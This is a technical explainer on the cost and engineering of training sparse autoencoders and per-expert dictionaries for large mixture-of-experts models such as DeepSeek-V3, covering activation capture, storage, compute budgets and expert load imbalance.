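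The process could probably run faster still. A model needs about two operations per active parameter for each token. If Kimi K2 Thinking has 32 billion active parameters, as K2.5 does, 14,000 tokens a second requires 112 trillion operations a second on each GPU. An H100 can theoretically do about nine times as many at 16-bit precision. Recording probably doesn't limit the speed, because one layer's activations amount to only about 200 MB a second for each node, less than a single solid-state drive can write.

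Goodfire trained an SAE on the activations and used its latents to change the model's reasoning as the model generated text. It gave examples of this but did not publish the SAE's reconstruction error, layer or number of latents. The Kimi K2 SAE was not on Goodfire's Hugging Face page in June 2026. The account is good evidence that a company can collect this much data from a trillion-parameter MoE, but it provides little evidence about the SAE's quality.

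### The DeepSeek-R1 dictionaries

Goodfire had already trained two SAEs on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, and released them in April 2025. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* calls them the first public SAEs for a model of this scale. Goodfire trained the general reasoning SAE on its own reasoning dataset, which it also released, and the other on OpenR1-Math, a public dataset of mathematical reasoning.

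Goodfire's model card is titled *DeepSeek R1 SAE l37*, which indicates that both SAEs belong to layer 37. The maths SAE has an input width of 7,168, four times as many latents (28,672), and 128 active latents per token, according to its configuration file in the *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37* repository. This is a small dictionary for R1, since the Qwen team used at least 16 times the model's width for a model less than a twentieth of R1's size. The general SAE may be the same size as the maths SAE, since the highest latent number in Goodfire's examples is 24,186.

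Goodfire doesn't report the number of training tokens, the reconstruction error or the exact point in the layer where it recorded activations. It also didn't release the training code or describe the custom inference engine it mentions. Other researchers can use the dictionaries but can't reproduce them or compare their accuracy with other SAEs'. Using them on new text requires running R1, so Goodfire also released a database of the passages that most activated each latent. Mistakes are also hard for outsiders to spot. For example, Goodfire first uploaded the wrong file for one of the SAEs and later replaced it.

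Goodfire found that the active latents in R1 changed considerably between the prompt, the model's reasoning and its final answer. Activations from web text alone would probably miss much of what the model represents while it reasons, which would justify the extra compute needed to generate responses. Goodfire also found tokens with unusually strong activations near the end of R1's standard opening phrase, "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". In most models, such tokens come at the start of the response. A few very large activations can dominate an SAE's training, so it matters where they occur. Zhuo and colleagues dealt with them by discarding any activation whose norm was more than 20 times the batch average.

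### Tools for other researchers

*vLLM-Lens* introduces a vLLM add-on that can read the residual stream of a very large MoE, so researchers no longer have to build a pipeline like Goodfire's to do this. It works with both tensor and expert parallelism, and records activations on only one GPU in each tensor-parallel group because the others hold identical copies. Running three lie-detection probes on 371 samples with 16 H100s took 3 minutes 22 seconds on DeepSeek V3.2 and 4 minutes 26 seconds on the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5.

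They also measured how much recording slows generation, which Goodfire didn't do. On a dense model with 30 billion parameters running on one GPU, collecting one layer's activations made generation about 20% slower. The standard Hugging Face library was about eight times slower than vLLM-Lens on the same task. vLLM-Lens keeps activations in ordinary memory until the model has finished a sample, then returns them to the user. This works well for a few hundred samples, but for billions of tokens a researcher would still need a way to write the data to disk continuously. *vLLM Hook*, another add-on, lets researchers add their own code for inspecting or changing activations and attention patterns.

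Researchers can read vectors other than the residual stream this way. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system for models split with tensor parallelism that also records the attention and feed-forward outputs of each layer. In an MoE model, the feed-forward output is the sum of the experts' outputs, so the same approach would collect the data for a whole-layer SAE trained on that sum. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) presents a Neuronpedia tool that can read and change activations at 34 points in a model. Some of those points are for newer models with several residual streams, where storing the full residual state would take several vectors per token.

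### Reaching a single expert's output

The outputs of single experts are harder to collect. Researchers usually record activations with hooks, which are short functions that run when a named part of the model finishes. In a simple implementation, each expert is a named part, and a hook can read its output. Inference servers instead run all the experts in a layer as one part, so a hook gets only the final sum of their outputs.

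vLLM processes an MoE layer in four steps: the router picks experts, the server sends tokens to them, the experts run, and the server combines the results. *Uncovering Intra-expert Activation Sparsity for Efficient Mixture-of-Expert Model Execution* (2026) shows that programmers can replace the third step without changing the others. The study did this to skip inactive neurons, but the same approach could let a researcher save each expert's output before the server combines it.

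The code for that step is complicated because it has to be fast. Servers use fused kernels, which are GPU programs that carry out several operations together. Intermediate results may stay in the GPU's small, fast memory and disappear when the kernel finishes. The kernels also rearrange tokens. *How Much Parallelism Is "Free"?* (2026) finds that vLLM and SGLang group tokens by expert and pad each group to a multiple of a fixed block size. With blocks of 64, an expert that receives 70 tokens would process 128 rows, 58 of them empty. A recorder would have to remove the empty rows and match the rest to their original tokens.

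A recorder that works with one kernel may not work with another, and vLLM's *fused moe* documentation lists more than ten implementations for different GPUs and number formats. A hook in the usual place may also record only a partial sum of the experts' outputs. In vLLM's code for a model called Inkling, for example, the experts' part of the layer returns each GPU's partial sum, and a later part of the layer combines them.

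Tensor parallelism creates another problem, because the GPUs may never compute the complete output of a single expert. For example, two GPUs might each hold half of the neurons in both of the toy layer's chosen experts.

| | GPU A's half | GPU B's half | Complete output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 (weight 0.75) | $(1, 1)$ | $(3, -1)$ | $(4, 0)$ |
| Expert 2 (weight 0.25) | $(2, 1)$ | $(-2, 3)$ | $(0, 4)$ |
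| Weighted sum | $(1.25, 1)$ | $(1.75, 0)$ | $(3, 1)$ |

The quickest method is for each GPU to add up its own column and send only the sum. The GPUs then add $(1.25, 1)$ and $(1.75, 0)$ to get the correct total of $(3, 1)$, but neither GPU ever calculates the individual expert outputs, $(4, 0)$ and $(0, 4)$. To record those, the GPUs would have to exchange a separate vector for every chosen expert, which would increase the traffic eightfold for DeepSeek-V3.

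Under expert parallelism, each token's expert outputs are complete but on different machines. Each GPU receives tokens from many others, so the recorder has to store a token number with every output to allow a token's eight outputs to be regrouped later. All of this is possible, but it takes careful programming for each model and server, and the programmer may have to redo some of it when the server's code changes.

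### Low precision and unstable routing

Large models usually run with low-precision weights, which take up less memory. At 16 bits per parameter, a trillion parameters would need 250 GB on each of eight GPUs, more than most GPUs have. Goodfire therefore probably ran Kimi K2 Thinking at lower precision, but it doesn't say so. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 largely in an 8-bit format, so its low-precision weights are the original ones. Other developers round the weights after training.

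The precision can differ within one layer. vLLM's code runs Inkling's routed experts in a 4-bit format called NVFP4 and keeps the experts that process every token at 16 bits. Apart from a shared scale, a 4-bit weight can only have a magnitude of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, so a weight of 2.4 becomes 2. The rounding changes every activation slightly. This does no harm if people train and use the dictionary on the same version of the model. A dictionary trained on one version and used on another may have a higher error, though there seems to be no published measurement for a model of this size.

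Rounding can have a larger effect when it changes which experts the router picks. Suppose the router picks the eight experts with the highest scores, and the eighth scores 1.000 while the ninth scores 0.999. An error of 0.002 in either score could swap them, which would change the layer's output abruptly. vLLM calculates Inkling's router scores in 32-bit precision, which reduces errors in that calculation, but the router's input already contains rounding errors from earlier layers.

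The router's choice can also depend on which other texts the server is processing. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions matters. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, $256 + 1$ rounds back to 256, so $(256 + 1) + 1 = 256$, while $256 + (1 + 1) = 258$. GPU programs often add in a different order for large batches than for small ones, so the same token can get slightly different router scores in different batches. Real programs usually add in 32 bits, which makes the differences much smaller than this, but even a small difference can change the choice when two experts are nearly tied. Once a different expert is chosen in one layer, all later layers receive different inputs, which may change the experts chosen there too.

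These changes matter little for training an SAE, because the model still computed each recorded vector. They cause problems when a researcher combines data from separate runs. If one run records the layer's input and another records the experts' outputs, a few tokens will have an output from an expert that wasn't active in the first run. When Goodfire processes text that Kimi K2 Thinking wrote earlier, the router also may not select exactly the same experts as it did when the model wrote the text.

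The remedy is to record the router's choices along with the activations. Developers who train MoE models with reinforcement learning also need these choices, because they generate text with one program and train with another, and training is more stable if both programs use the same experts. This may be why vLLM now has a module called "routed_experts_capturer". Researchers studying experts could use the same records.

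### How much space the activations need

The storage needed for $T$ tokens is

$$T \times \text{numbers per token} \times \text{bytes per number}$$

Storing one activation vector per token for 3 billion tokens, at a width of 7,168 and two bytes per number, takes $3\times10^9 \times 7{,}168 \times 2 \approx 43$ TB. The table gives the storage needed for other choices. These figures are calculated from DeepSeek-V3's dimensions and assume no compression.

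| What to store | Numbers per token | Space for 3 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One vector, such as the residual stream or the summed output | 7,168 | 43 TB |
| Hidden neurons of the eight chosen experts | 16,384 | 98 TB |
| Outputs of the eight chosen experts | 57,344 | 344 TB |
| One vector at each of the model's 61 layers | 437,248 | 2.6 PB |

Storing one layer's activations is easy for a company and possible for a well-funded university group. Storing every layer's takes 2.6 petabytes. At Goodfire's speed, recording all layers would produce over 12 GB of data a second on every node, compared with 200 MB for one layer.

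DeepSeek-V3's hidden expert neurons take less than a third of the space of the expert outputs and contain at least as much information, since multiplying them by the expert's last matrix, $W_{\text{down}}$, gives the output. So there is no good reason to store the outputs if the hidden neurons are available. In Mixtral, the outputs take less space than the hidden neurons because the experts are wider than the residual stream.

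### Recomputing the experts

A researcher can save even more space by storing only the router's choices and the layer's input, which is the same for all the experts. The researcher can rerun the experts later without the rest of the model.

This requires storing one vector of 7,168 values per token, along with the indices of the eight selected experts and their router weights. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 routed experts per layer, so each index fits in one byte. With two bytes for each weight, the routing information takes 24 bytes per token, or 72 GB for 3 billion tokens, and the total is still about 43 TB. Training a transcoder for each expert would require storing the input and all eight expert outputs, which would take 387 TB.

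The routed experts of one layer have

$$256 \times 3 \times 7{,}168 \times 2{,}048 \approx 11.3 \text{ billion}$$

parameters. They take up 11.3 GB at 8 bits or 22.5 GB at 16 bits, so they fit on one ordinary data-centre GPU. The shared expert adds only 44 million parameters. To produce training data, the researcher reads a batch of inputs from disk, groups the tokens by expert, runs the experts and passes their outputs to the dictionary. The outputs never need to go to disk.

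This also takes little computation. Running eight experts on one token takes about 0.7 billion operations, compared with roughly 74 billion for the whole model. At a realistic H100 speed of 300 trillion operations a second, one GPU could process all 3 billion tokens in about two hours. Reading 43 TB in that time would require 6 GB a second, so the disks would probably be the bottleneck.

Recomputing avoids most of the problems with inference servers. Since the researcher runs the experts in a simple program, an ordinary hook can read any output or hidden neuron. The stored routing choices ensure that the same experts run, even on tokens where two experts were nearly tied. The researcher needs the same low-precision weights as in the original run. To check the recomputation, the researcher can store the layer's original summed output for a small sample of tokens and compare it with the recomputed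 sum.

The method works only if the researcher records the right vector. An MoE layer's input comes from the residual stream after attention has added its output, but Goodfire recorded the stream at the end of a layer. Computing the input to the next set of experts from that recording requires running the next layer's attention, which uses the earlier tokens of the same sequence. Goodfire could do this because it keeps its sequences together, but Zhuo and colleagues kept only some of the tokens from each text, so they couldn't have done it with their stored data.

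A researcher interested in one expert needs to store even less. If the router spreads tokens evenly, each DeepSeek-V3 expert processes about 94 million of the 3 billion tokens, and their inputs take up 1.3 TB, which fits on a single drive. Nobody seems to have published results from recomputing experts in a model as large as DeepSeek-V3, but the method doesn't depend on the size of the whole model once the inputs are on disk.

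### Storing or streaming

Instead of storing activations, a researcher can stream them directly from the model to the dictionary's training program and delete them after use. This needs almost no disk space, but the model has to run again for every new training run, and its GPUs sit idle whenever the training program can't keep up.

Whether it is cheaper to store activations or collect them again depends on how many layers the researcher wants and how long the data would stay on disk. Cloud storage typically costs around 2 cents per gigabyte per month, so Goodfire's 33 TB would cost about $660 a month. Collecting the data again would cost about $960 by the earlier estimate, or about as much as storing one layer for six weeks. Storing is better for a team that plans to train several dictionaries on one layer within that time, for example to compare different sizes.

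For all 61 layers, storage at the same compression would cost about $40,000 a month, while running the model again would cost little more than before, because a single pass computes every layer. Streaming is clearly cheaper here if there are enough GPUs to train all the dictionaries at once. A team can also train several dictionaries of different sizes on the same stream, which removes one of the main reasons for storing a single layer. Stored data still lets a researcher repeat an experiment exactly, or retrain after fixing a mistake in the training code, without running the large model again.

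The activations need shuffling because tokens from one document tend to concern the same subject, so a batch made from a few documents represents the dataset poorly. The problem is worse for per-expert dictionaries, because related tokens often go to the same experts. Without shuffling, some experts would receive many tokens in a batch and others hardly any.

Zhuo and colleagues kept only 512 activations from each text, stored them all before training, and drew each batch at random from the whole collection. Their 3.2 billion activations came from about 6 million texts, so a typical batch of 8,192 would contain only about five pairs of activations from the same text. At Qwen3-30B-A3B's width of 2,048, the collection would take up 13 TB per layer as 16-bit numbers.

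With streaming, the program can draw only from the activations it holds in memory. A buffer of 10 million DeepSeek-V3 vectors needs 143 GB, which fits in the main memory of a large server. If each document has 5,000 tokens, the buffer holds 2,000 documents, and a random batch of 8,192 tokens contains about four from each. This mixes documents much better than using them one after another, but less thoroughly than in Zhuo and colleagues' batches.

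A streaming program could also keep only 512 activations from each document, so that the buffer holds about ten times as many documents. But the model would still have to process each document up to the last token the program keeps. If the program selected tokens at random from 5,000-token documents, collecting 3 billion activations would mean processing about 29 billion tokens, which would take Goodfire's ten nodes about 58 hours instead of six. The extra processing mattered less to Zhuo and colleagues, whose model uses only 3.3 billion parameters per token. Shorter documents would reduce the extra processing, but the dictionary would then learn nothing about how the model represents text late in a long document.

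Per-expert dictionaries are another way to avoid moving data. Each bank in NR-SAE needs only its own expert's outputs, so under expert parallelism the GPU that holds an expert could also train that expert's bank. Training would not require moving the outputs off the GPU or matching them with the token's other seven outputs. The GPU would need enough spare memory for the dictionary, its gradients and the optimizer state alongside the model's weights.

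## What a dictionary costs to train

Once the activations are available, training a dictionary on one layer of a very large MoE model is fairly cheap. It becomes expensive when a researcher trains one for every layer, or trains each one until it stops improving. Nobody seems to have published the cost for a model as large as DeepSeek-V3, so the budgets here are calculated from that model's dimensions. They assume that a GPU performs 300 trillion operations a second, about 30% of an H100's theoretical 16-bit speed, and costs $2 an hour.

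### One layer

Take a whole-layer dictionary with $2^{20}$ latents (1,048,576), as many as Zhuo and colleagues used. With 7,168 numbers in each encoder and decoder vector, the dictionary has

$$2 \times 2^{20} \times 7{,}168 \approx 15.0 \text{ billion}$$

parameters. Training takes much more memory than storing them. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TopoEP*, give the usual breakdown for Adam, the standard optimizer: two bytes for each parameter, two for its gradient, four for a more precise copy of the parameter, and eight for two running averages of past gradients. At 16 bytes per parameter, the dictionary needs 241 GB, which is just too much for three H100s. Bistras and Johnson kept their parameters only in 16-bit form, which would reduce the total to about 180 GB.

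*Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) applies the usual estimate of training compute to SAEs, which is six operations per parameter for each token. Here that is $9.0\times10^{10}$ operations per token. DeepSeek-V3 needs about $7.4\times10^{10}$ to process a token, so training one dictionary on a token takes slightly more computation than running the whole model on it. Training on 3 billion tokens takes about 250 GPU-hours, or $500. Collecting the activations would take roughly 480 GPU-hours at the speed Goodfire reported for Kimi K2 Thinking.

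Most of the training computation is avoidable. Each step involves six large matrix products: the encoder's forward pass, the decoder's forward pass, and one each for the gradients of the encoder, the decoder, the latents and the bias. Without exploiting sparsity, each product takes about 15 billion operations per token. But if only 64 latents are active, the decoder's forward pass needs only 64 of the decoder's million columns, which takes 0.9 million operations. Gao and colleagues wrote GPU programs that use this sparsity in every product except the encoder's forward pass, which still has to score every latent to find the 64 largest.

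In theory, this reduces the GPU time needed for training by up to a factor of six, to 42 GPU-hours in the example. The actual saving will be smaller, since GPUs are less efficient at fetching scattered columns than at multiplying large blocks. The extra loss term that revives dead latents also adds about 10% to the computation.

The encoder's scores also take up memory. Gao and colleagues trained on batches of 131,072 tokens, and storing a million 16-bit scores for each token would take 275 GB, more than the parameters, gradients and optimizer state combined. Processing the batch in smaller pieces avoids holding all the scores at once.

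### How long to train

Three billion tokens may be far too few for a dictionary this large. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens a dictionary needs to converge grows roughly as $n^{0.65}$ for GPT-4, where $n$ is the number of latents. In one of their experiments, dictionaries with 65,536 latents took between 2.0 and 7.9 billion tokens to converge, depending on the learning rate. Extrapolating to a million latents gives roughly 10 to 50 billion. They trained their largest dictionary, with 16 million latents, on 40 billion tokens and ran out of compute before it converged.

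For a fixed amount of compute, a larger dictionary whose training stops early reconstructs better than a smaller one trained to convergence, so convergence isn't necessarily the right goal. But Gao and colleagues point out that researchers want the latents rather than the reconstructions, and that reconstruction error makes dictionaries with more latents look better than they are. They recommend a compromise between stopping early and training to convergence.

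Further spending brings slow returns either way. For dictionaries trained to make the best use of their compute, Gao and colleagues fitted

$$\text{error} = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}$$

where $C$ is the compute as a fraction of what GPT-4's pretraining used. Ten times as much compute reduces the part of the error above 0.09 by only 18%.

The table gives compute budgets for several dictionaries at DeepSeek-V3's width. The first has the same number of latents as Goodfire's maths SAE for DeepSeek-R1. The last column counts only the encoder's forward pass, so a good implementation should use an amount of compute between the figures in the last two columns.

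| Dictionary | Tokens | Parameters | Training memory | GPU-hours, ignoring sparsity | GPU-hours, encoder pass only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28,672 latents | 3 billion | 0.4 billion | 7 GB | 7 | 1 |
| 1 million latents | 3 billion | 15 billion | 241 GB | 250 | 42 |
| 1 million latents | 40 billion | 15 billion | 241 GB | 3,300 | 560 |
| 16 million latents | 40 billion | 241 billion | 3.8 TB | 53,000 | 8,900 |
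| 1 million latents at each of 58 MoE layers | 3 billion | 872 billion | 14 TB | 14,500 | 2,400 |
| 1 million latents at each of 58 MoE layers | 40 billion | 872 billion | 14 TB | 194,000 | 32,000 |

A full set of dictionaries for DeepSeek-V3 would have more parameters than the model's 671 billion. The wider *Qwen-Scope* dictionaries for Qwen3-30B-A3B already have nearly as many parameters as their model, about 26 billion across 48 layers.

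Even the cost in the last row is small compared with the cost of training the model. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, reports that training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours. Training all 58 dictionaries on 40 billion tokens would take between 1% and 7% of that. A developer could easily afford the $65,000 to $390,000 this would cost, but most university groups could not, particularly since one run is rarely enough. Gao and colleagues chose their learning rates by trying several on small dictionaries and extrapolating, which is much cheaper than repeating the full run.

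Since then, nobody outside OpenAI seems to have published an MoE dictionary as large as the one for GPT-4. Even Zhuo and colleagues' dictionaries have only a sixteenth as many latents. The 2024 training method is still in use, however, as the Qwen team took its loss term for dead latents directly from Gao and colleagues, including the weight of 1/32.

### Splitting the dictionary by expert

The same million latents could be split into 256 banks of 4,096, one for each routed expert in a DeepSeek-V3 layer. The model routes each token to eight of these experts, so the encoders would score only 32,768 of the 1,048,576 latents per token, or 1/32.

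| | Whole-layer dictionary | 256 banks |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 15 billion | 15 billion |
| Training memory, without scores | 241 GB | 241 GB |
| Latents scored per token | 1,048,576 | 32,768 |
| Memory for scores, batch of 131,072 | 275 GB | 8.6 GB |
| GPU-hours for encoding 3 billion tokens | 42 | 1.3 |
| GPU-hours for optimizer, batches of 131,072 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| GPU-hours for optimizer, batches of 8,192 | 12.8 | 12.8 |

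Encoding now takes so little compute that other work accounts for most of the total. If the researcher stored only the layer's input, rerunning the eight experts takes about 0.7 billion operations per token, compared with 0.5 billion for scoring the latents in their banks.

With batches of 8,192 tokens, the optimizer takes ten times as long as the encoders. Adam reads and rewrites its records for every parameter at every step, moving about 28 bytes per parameter, or 420 GB in total. An H100 can move about 3.35 TB a second, so each optimizer step takes 0.13 GPU-seconds, however few latents were active. Training on 3 billion tokens takes 366,000 steps. This fits Bistras and Johnson's suspicion that optimizer work slowed NR-SAE's training.

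Much of that optimizer work is wasted on latents that are not active in the batch. With 64 active latents per token, each latent is active only 0.5 times on average in a batch of 8,192 tokens. If activations were spread at random, 61% of latents would not be active at all, but Adam would still update them. Whole banks are usually not the problem, since each receives an average of 256 tokens per batch. Batches of 131,072 tokens raise the average to eight activations per latent and cut the number of optimizer steps by a factor of 16. Another option is an optimizer that skips latents without a gradient, though rarely active latents would then keep old momentum for longer.

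### Do the banks run out of data?

With per-expert dictionaries, each bank trains only on the tokens its expert processes. With 3 billion tokens and 8 of 256 experts running on each, that is about 94 million tokens per bank on average, or 1/32 of the total. A common worry is that this is too few, but each bank is also only 1/256 of the whole dictionary.

What matters for learning a latent is how often it is active, because it receives little or no training on other tokens. Let $T$ be the number of tokens, $K$ the total number of active latents per token and $n$ the total number of latents. In a whole-layer dictionary, each latent is active $TK/n$ times on average. With $N$ experts of which $k$ run on each token, a bank receives $Tk/N$ tokens, uses $K/k$ latents on each, and has $n/N$ latents in total. The average is therefore

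$$\frac{(Tk/N)\,(K/k)}{n/N} = \frac{TK}{n}$$

which is the same. For 3 billion tokens and 64 active latents, both designs give about 183,000 activations per latent. Splitting the dictionary doesn't reduce the average amount of training that each latent receives.

Gao and colleagues' rule for convergence gives a similar answer. A dictionary with 1/256 as many latents should need $256^{-0.65}$, or about 1/37, as many tokens, and the average bank gets slightly more than that, 1/32. The rule comes from the residual streams of other models and may not hold for the outputs of single experts, but it gives no reason to expect a shortage of tokens. Their results do suggest raising the learning rate. The largest rate at which training converges falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of latents, so a bank of 4,096 latents could use a rate about 16 times as high as a dictionary with a million.

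### The experts that rarely run

These are averages, and experts don't receive equal numbers of tokens. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (*ISER-MoE*, 2026) recorded which experts DeepSeek-V4-Pro used on a mixture of maths, science, coding and other prompts. The model has 384 experts in each layer and picks six per token. The four busiest experts in a layer received 13.0% of its assignments on average, compared with 1.04% under an even load. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, Zhu and colleagues found that the busiest expert in a layer received about seven times the average number of tokens on both maths and code. Since the average expert in that model runs on 6.25% of tokens, the busiest ran on nearly half.

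Rarely used experts matter more for the risk of starvation. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) measures how often DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a smaller model with 64 experts per layer, uses each expert on a set of maths problems. It reports a Gini coefficient of 0.43, where 0 means perfectly even use and a value near 1 means one expert did everything.

We can roughly estimate the least-used expert's load by assuming that loads are lognormally distributed, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. With a Gini coefficient of 0.43, the least-used of 256 experts would get about 7.5% of the average load, and the busiest about seven times the average. The estimate for the busiest expert is close to what Zhu and colleagues measured, which suggests that the lognormal assumption is reasonable, though this is only weak evidence for the estimate of the least-used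 expert.

If the rarest expert received 7.5% as many tokens as the average expert, it would process 7 million of the 3 billion tokens, and each latent in its bank would be active about 14,000 times. The average is 183,000, so the bank would probably be undertrained. It would probably still be of some use, because 14,000 is nearly three times as many activations as the average NR-SAE latent had in Bistras and Johnson's whole experiment.

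How evenly the load is spread across experts depends heavily on the text. *MoE-Beyond* (2025) also studies DeepSeek-V2-Lite and finds that every expert in one layer received between 800 and 1,400 activations over 122 prompts, although single prompts used a few experts heavily. This is only one layer, but it suggests that loads can be much more even on mixed text than on maths alone. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, DeepSeek kept the load balanced throughout training by monitoring it over each whole batch. Training dictionaries on text that resembles that training data should therefore give fairly even loads, while training them only on maths should leave some experts rarely used.

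Expert use could be far more uneven in a model trained without such balancing. *Yuan3.0 Ultra* (2026) reports that in a test model with 20 billion parameters, the loads of the most-used and least-used experts could differ by several orders of magnitude. An expert with a thousandth of the average load would process only 94,000 of the 3 billion tokens, and each of its latents would be active about 180 times, which would be too little data to train the bank well.

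A whole-layer dictionary wouldn't supply the missing examples. Training would probably assign fewer than 4,096 of its latents to the rare expert, because latents that describe common tokens reduce the total error more. Separate banks at least reserve some capacity for each expert.

Researchers could also make each bank's size proportional to its expert's load, which would give every latent the same average number of activations. But a rarely used expert may still do something complicated and important. In *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning*, keeping only the most-used 75% of experts reduced accuracy on maths benchmarks by more than 10%.

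Collecting more data for the rare experts may be a better remedy. *EAQuant* (2025) does this for quantization, which rounds a model's weights and uses sample text to choose the rounding. When an expert gets too few tokens, the method keeps sampling text until the expert reaches a target, for example twice the average. For a dictionary, raising the rarest expert from 7 million tokens to 94 million by sampling the same mixture would require processing about 40 billion tokens, or roughly 6,400 GPU-hours at Goodfire's speed. Stopping the model at the layer in question would save part of that time. Searching for texts that use the expert would take even less compute, but the bank would then reflect the kinds of text the researcher happened to find.

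Rare experts also need a different test for dead latents. Programs usually count a latent as dead if it hasn't fired for 10 million tokens. The rarest expert in the estimate above would process only about 23,000 of those tokens, so a program that counted all of them could mark useful latents as dead. It should count only the tokens that reached the bank.

### Dividing the work among GPUs

When each layer has its own dictionary, the easiest way to divide the work is by layer, because the dictionaries don't interact and each can train on its own group of GPUs. But a single dictionary with a million latents is still too large for one H100, and it can be divided in several ways.

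Under data parallelism, every GPU holds a full copy of the dictionary and processes different tokens. The GPUs average their gradients after each batch so the copies stay identical. This is simple and works well for small dictionaries. At DeepSeek-V3's width, a dictionary with 131,072 latents needs 30 GB for training and fits easily on each GPU, but one with a million latents does not.

Dividing the dictionary by latents solves the memory problem. With eight GPUs, each would hold 131,072 latents and score them for every token. The GPUs then have to find the top 64 latents overall. Sending all million scores would be slow, so each GPU sends only its best candidates. Gao and colleagues capped the number of candidates at twice a GPU's expected share, so the cap here would be 16. If one GPU held 20 of the true top 64, the cap would exclude four of them for that token. Each GPU then computes its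 part of the reconstruction from the chosen latents, and the GPUs add the parts together.

Gao and colleagues split their largest dictionary into 512 parts, each with about 32,000 latents, and combined this with data parallelism. Large batches were important because they spread the communication overhead over more tokens. Pipeline parallelism, which gives each GPU different layers, and FSDP, which gathers the parameters of one layer at a time, were of no use because an SAE has only an encoder and a decoder. Gao and colleagues report that a simple implementation could be ten times slower than theirs at the largest sizes.

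Per-expert banks can naturally be divided among GPUs by expert. Eight GPUs would hold 32 banks each, and a token's expert outputs would go only to the GPUs with the matching banks. Each bank selects its own active latents, so the GPUs don't have to compare scores. Mudide and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for Switch SAEs, with each bank on its own GPU. But they train their router to spread tokens evenly among the banks, whereas NR-SAE has to use the model's routing.

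Uneven choices leave some GPUs waiting for others. Measurements from running MoE models give an idea of how long they wait. Peng and colleagues placed DeepSeek-V4-Pro's experts on GPUs in numerical order. With 8,192 tokens per GPU, the busiest GPU had 1.20 times the average load on 4 GPUs, 1.44 times on 8, and 2.24 times on 24. If time were proportional to load, the average GPU among the 24 would be idle 55% of the time. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) estimates directly that perfectly even loads on eight GPUs would shorten the time in MoE layers by 29% for gpt-oss-20b and 18% for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

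Putting several banks on each GPU evens out the load, because busy and quiet experts partly cancel out. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) reports this effect for DeepSeek-R1 with eight experts per GPU instead of one. Deliberately choosing which banks share a GPU works better still. Peng and colleagues found that a fixed arrangement based on past loads removes most of the imbalance, but not the part that changes from batch to batch. Zhu and colleagues saw between 16% and 20% of the eight busiest experts change from one batch to the next.

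Dictionary training has an advantage here over running a model for users. If the activations and routing choices are already on disk, the researcher can count each expert's tokens before training and arrange the banks to match. Shuffling the tokens should also remove most of the variation between batches.

Small matrix products are harder to avoid when the banks share a batch. To process even one token, a GPU has to read the bank's 59 MB encoder. At the speeds assumed here, a bank needs about 90 tokens before the calculations take as long as the reading. The average bank gets 256 tokens from a batch of 8,192, but the rarest expert in the earlier estimate would supply only 19, so the GPU would spend most of its time on that bank waiting for memory. A batch of 131,072 would give the same bank about 300 tokens.

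If each bank reconstructs only its own expert's output, the researcher could instead train every bank as a separate job. Each bank has 59 million parameters and needs under 1 GB of memory for training, so one GPU could hold dozens. Every job would fill its batches with tokens for its own expert, which avoids small matrix products, and a GPU that finished early could start on the next bank. However, each token's input goes to eight jobs, so the program would read 344 TB from disk instead of 43 TB unless banks on the same machine shared the data. Separate jobs also wouldn't work if the banks had to reconstruct the experts' summed output together, because each bank's error would then depend on what the others produce.

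## Using the experts' own neurons instead of a trained dictionary

Training a dictionary is worth the expense only if a layer's own neurons are too hard to interpret. In dense models they usually are, but a neuron in an MoE layer runs only on the tokens that the router sends to its expert, so it may respond to fewer unrelated things. If so, researchers could describe the neurons directly, without training a dictionary.

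Using neurons also introduces no reconstruction error, as long as the researcher keeps all of them. Trained dictionaries always introduce some, which can make the model perform much worse. In *Monet*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) replaced the feed-forward outputs of Gemma 2 2B, a small dense model, with SAE reconstructions, and its average score on eight benchmarks fell from 0.571 to 0.473.

### An MoE layer as one wide network

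Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, rewrite an MoE layer as a single feed-forward network with a very wide hidden layer. Let $h^{(i)}$ be the hidden neurons of expert $i$ and $W^{(i)}_{\text{down}}$ its last matrix, and set $g_i(x) = 0$ for every expert that the router didn't pick. Then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i(x)\,W^{(i)}_{\text{down}}h^{(i)} = \big[\,W^{(1)}_{\text{down}} \cdots W^{(N)}_{\text{down}}\,\big]\begin{bmatrix} g_1(x)\,h^{(1)} \\ \vdots \\ g_N(x)\,h^{(N)} \end{bmatrix} = W z$$

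This form is exact. It places the experts' matrices side by side, stacks their neurons into one long vector $z$, and moves each expert's router weight into $z$. A shared expert would add its own neurons to $z$ with a weight of 1.

In the toy layer from the first section, experts 1 and 2 ran with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and output $(4, 0)$ and $(0, 4)$. Suppose each expert has two neurons. Expert 1's have activations of 3 and 1 and write along $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -3)$. Expert 2's have activations of 2 and −2 and write along $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. With four routed experts, the long vector is

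$$z = (2.25,\ 0.75,\ 0.5,\ -0.5,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0)$$

and multiplying each entry by its direction and adding up gives $(3, 1)$, the same weighted sum as before.

This has the same form as a dictionary's decoder, which is a long list of fixed directions with most activations at zero. The sizes are similar too. A layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B has 98,304 neurons, or 48 times the model's width, which is between the two dictionary sizes in *Qwen-Scope*.

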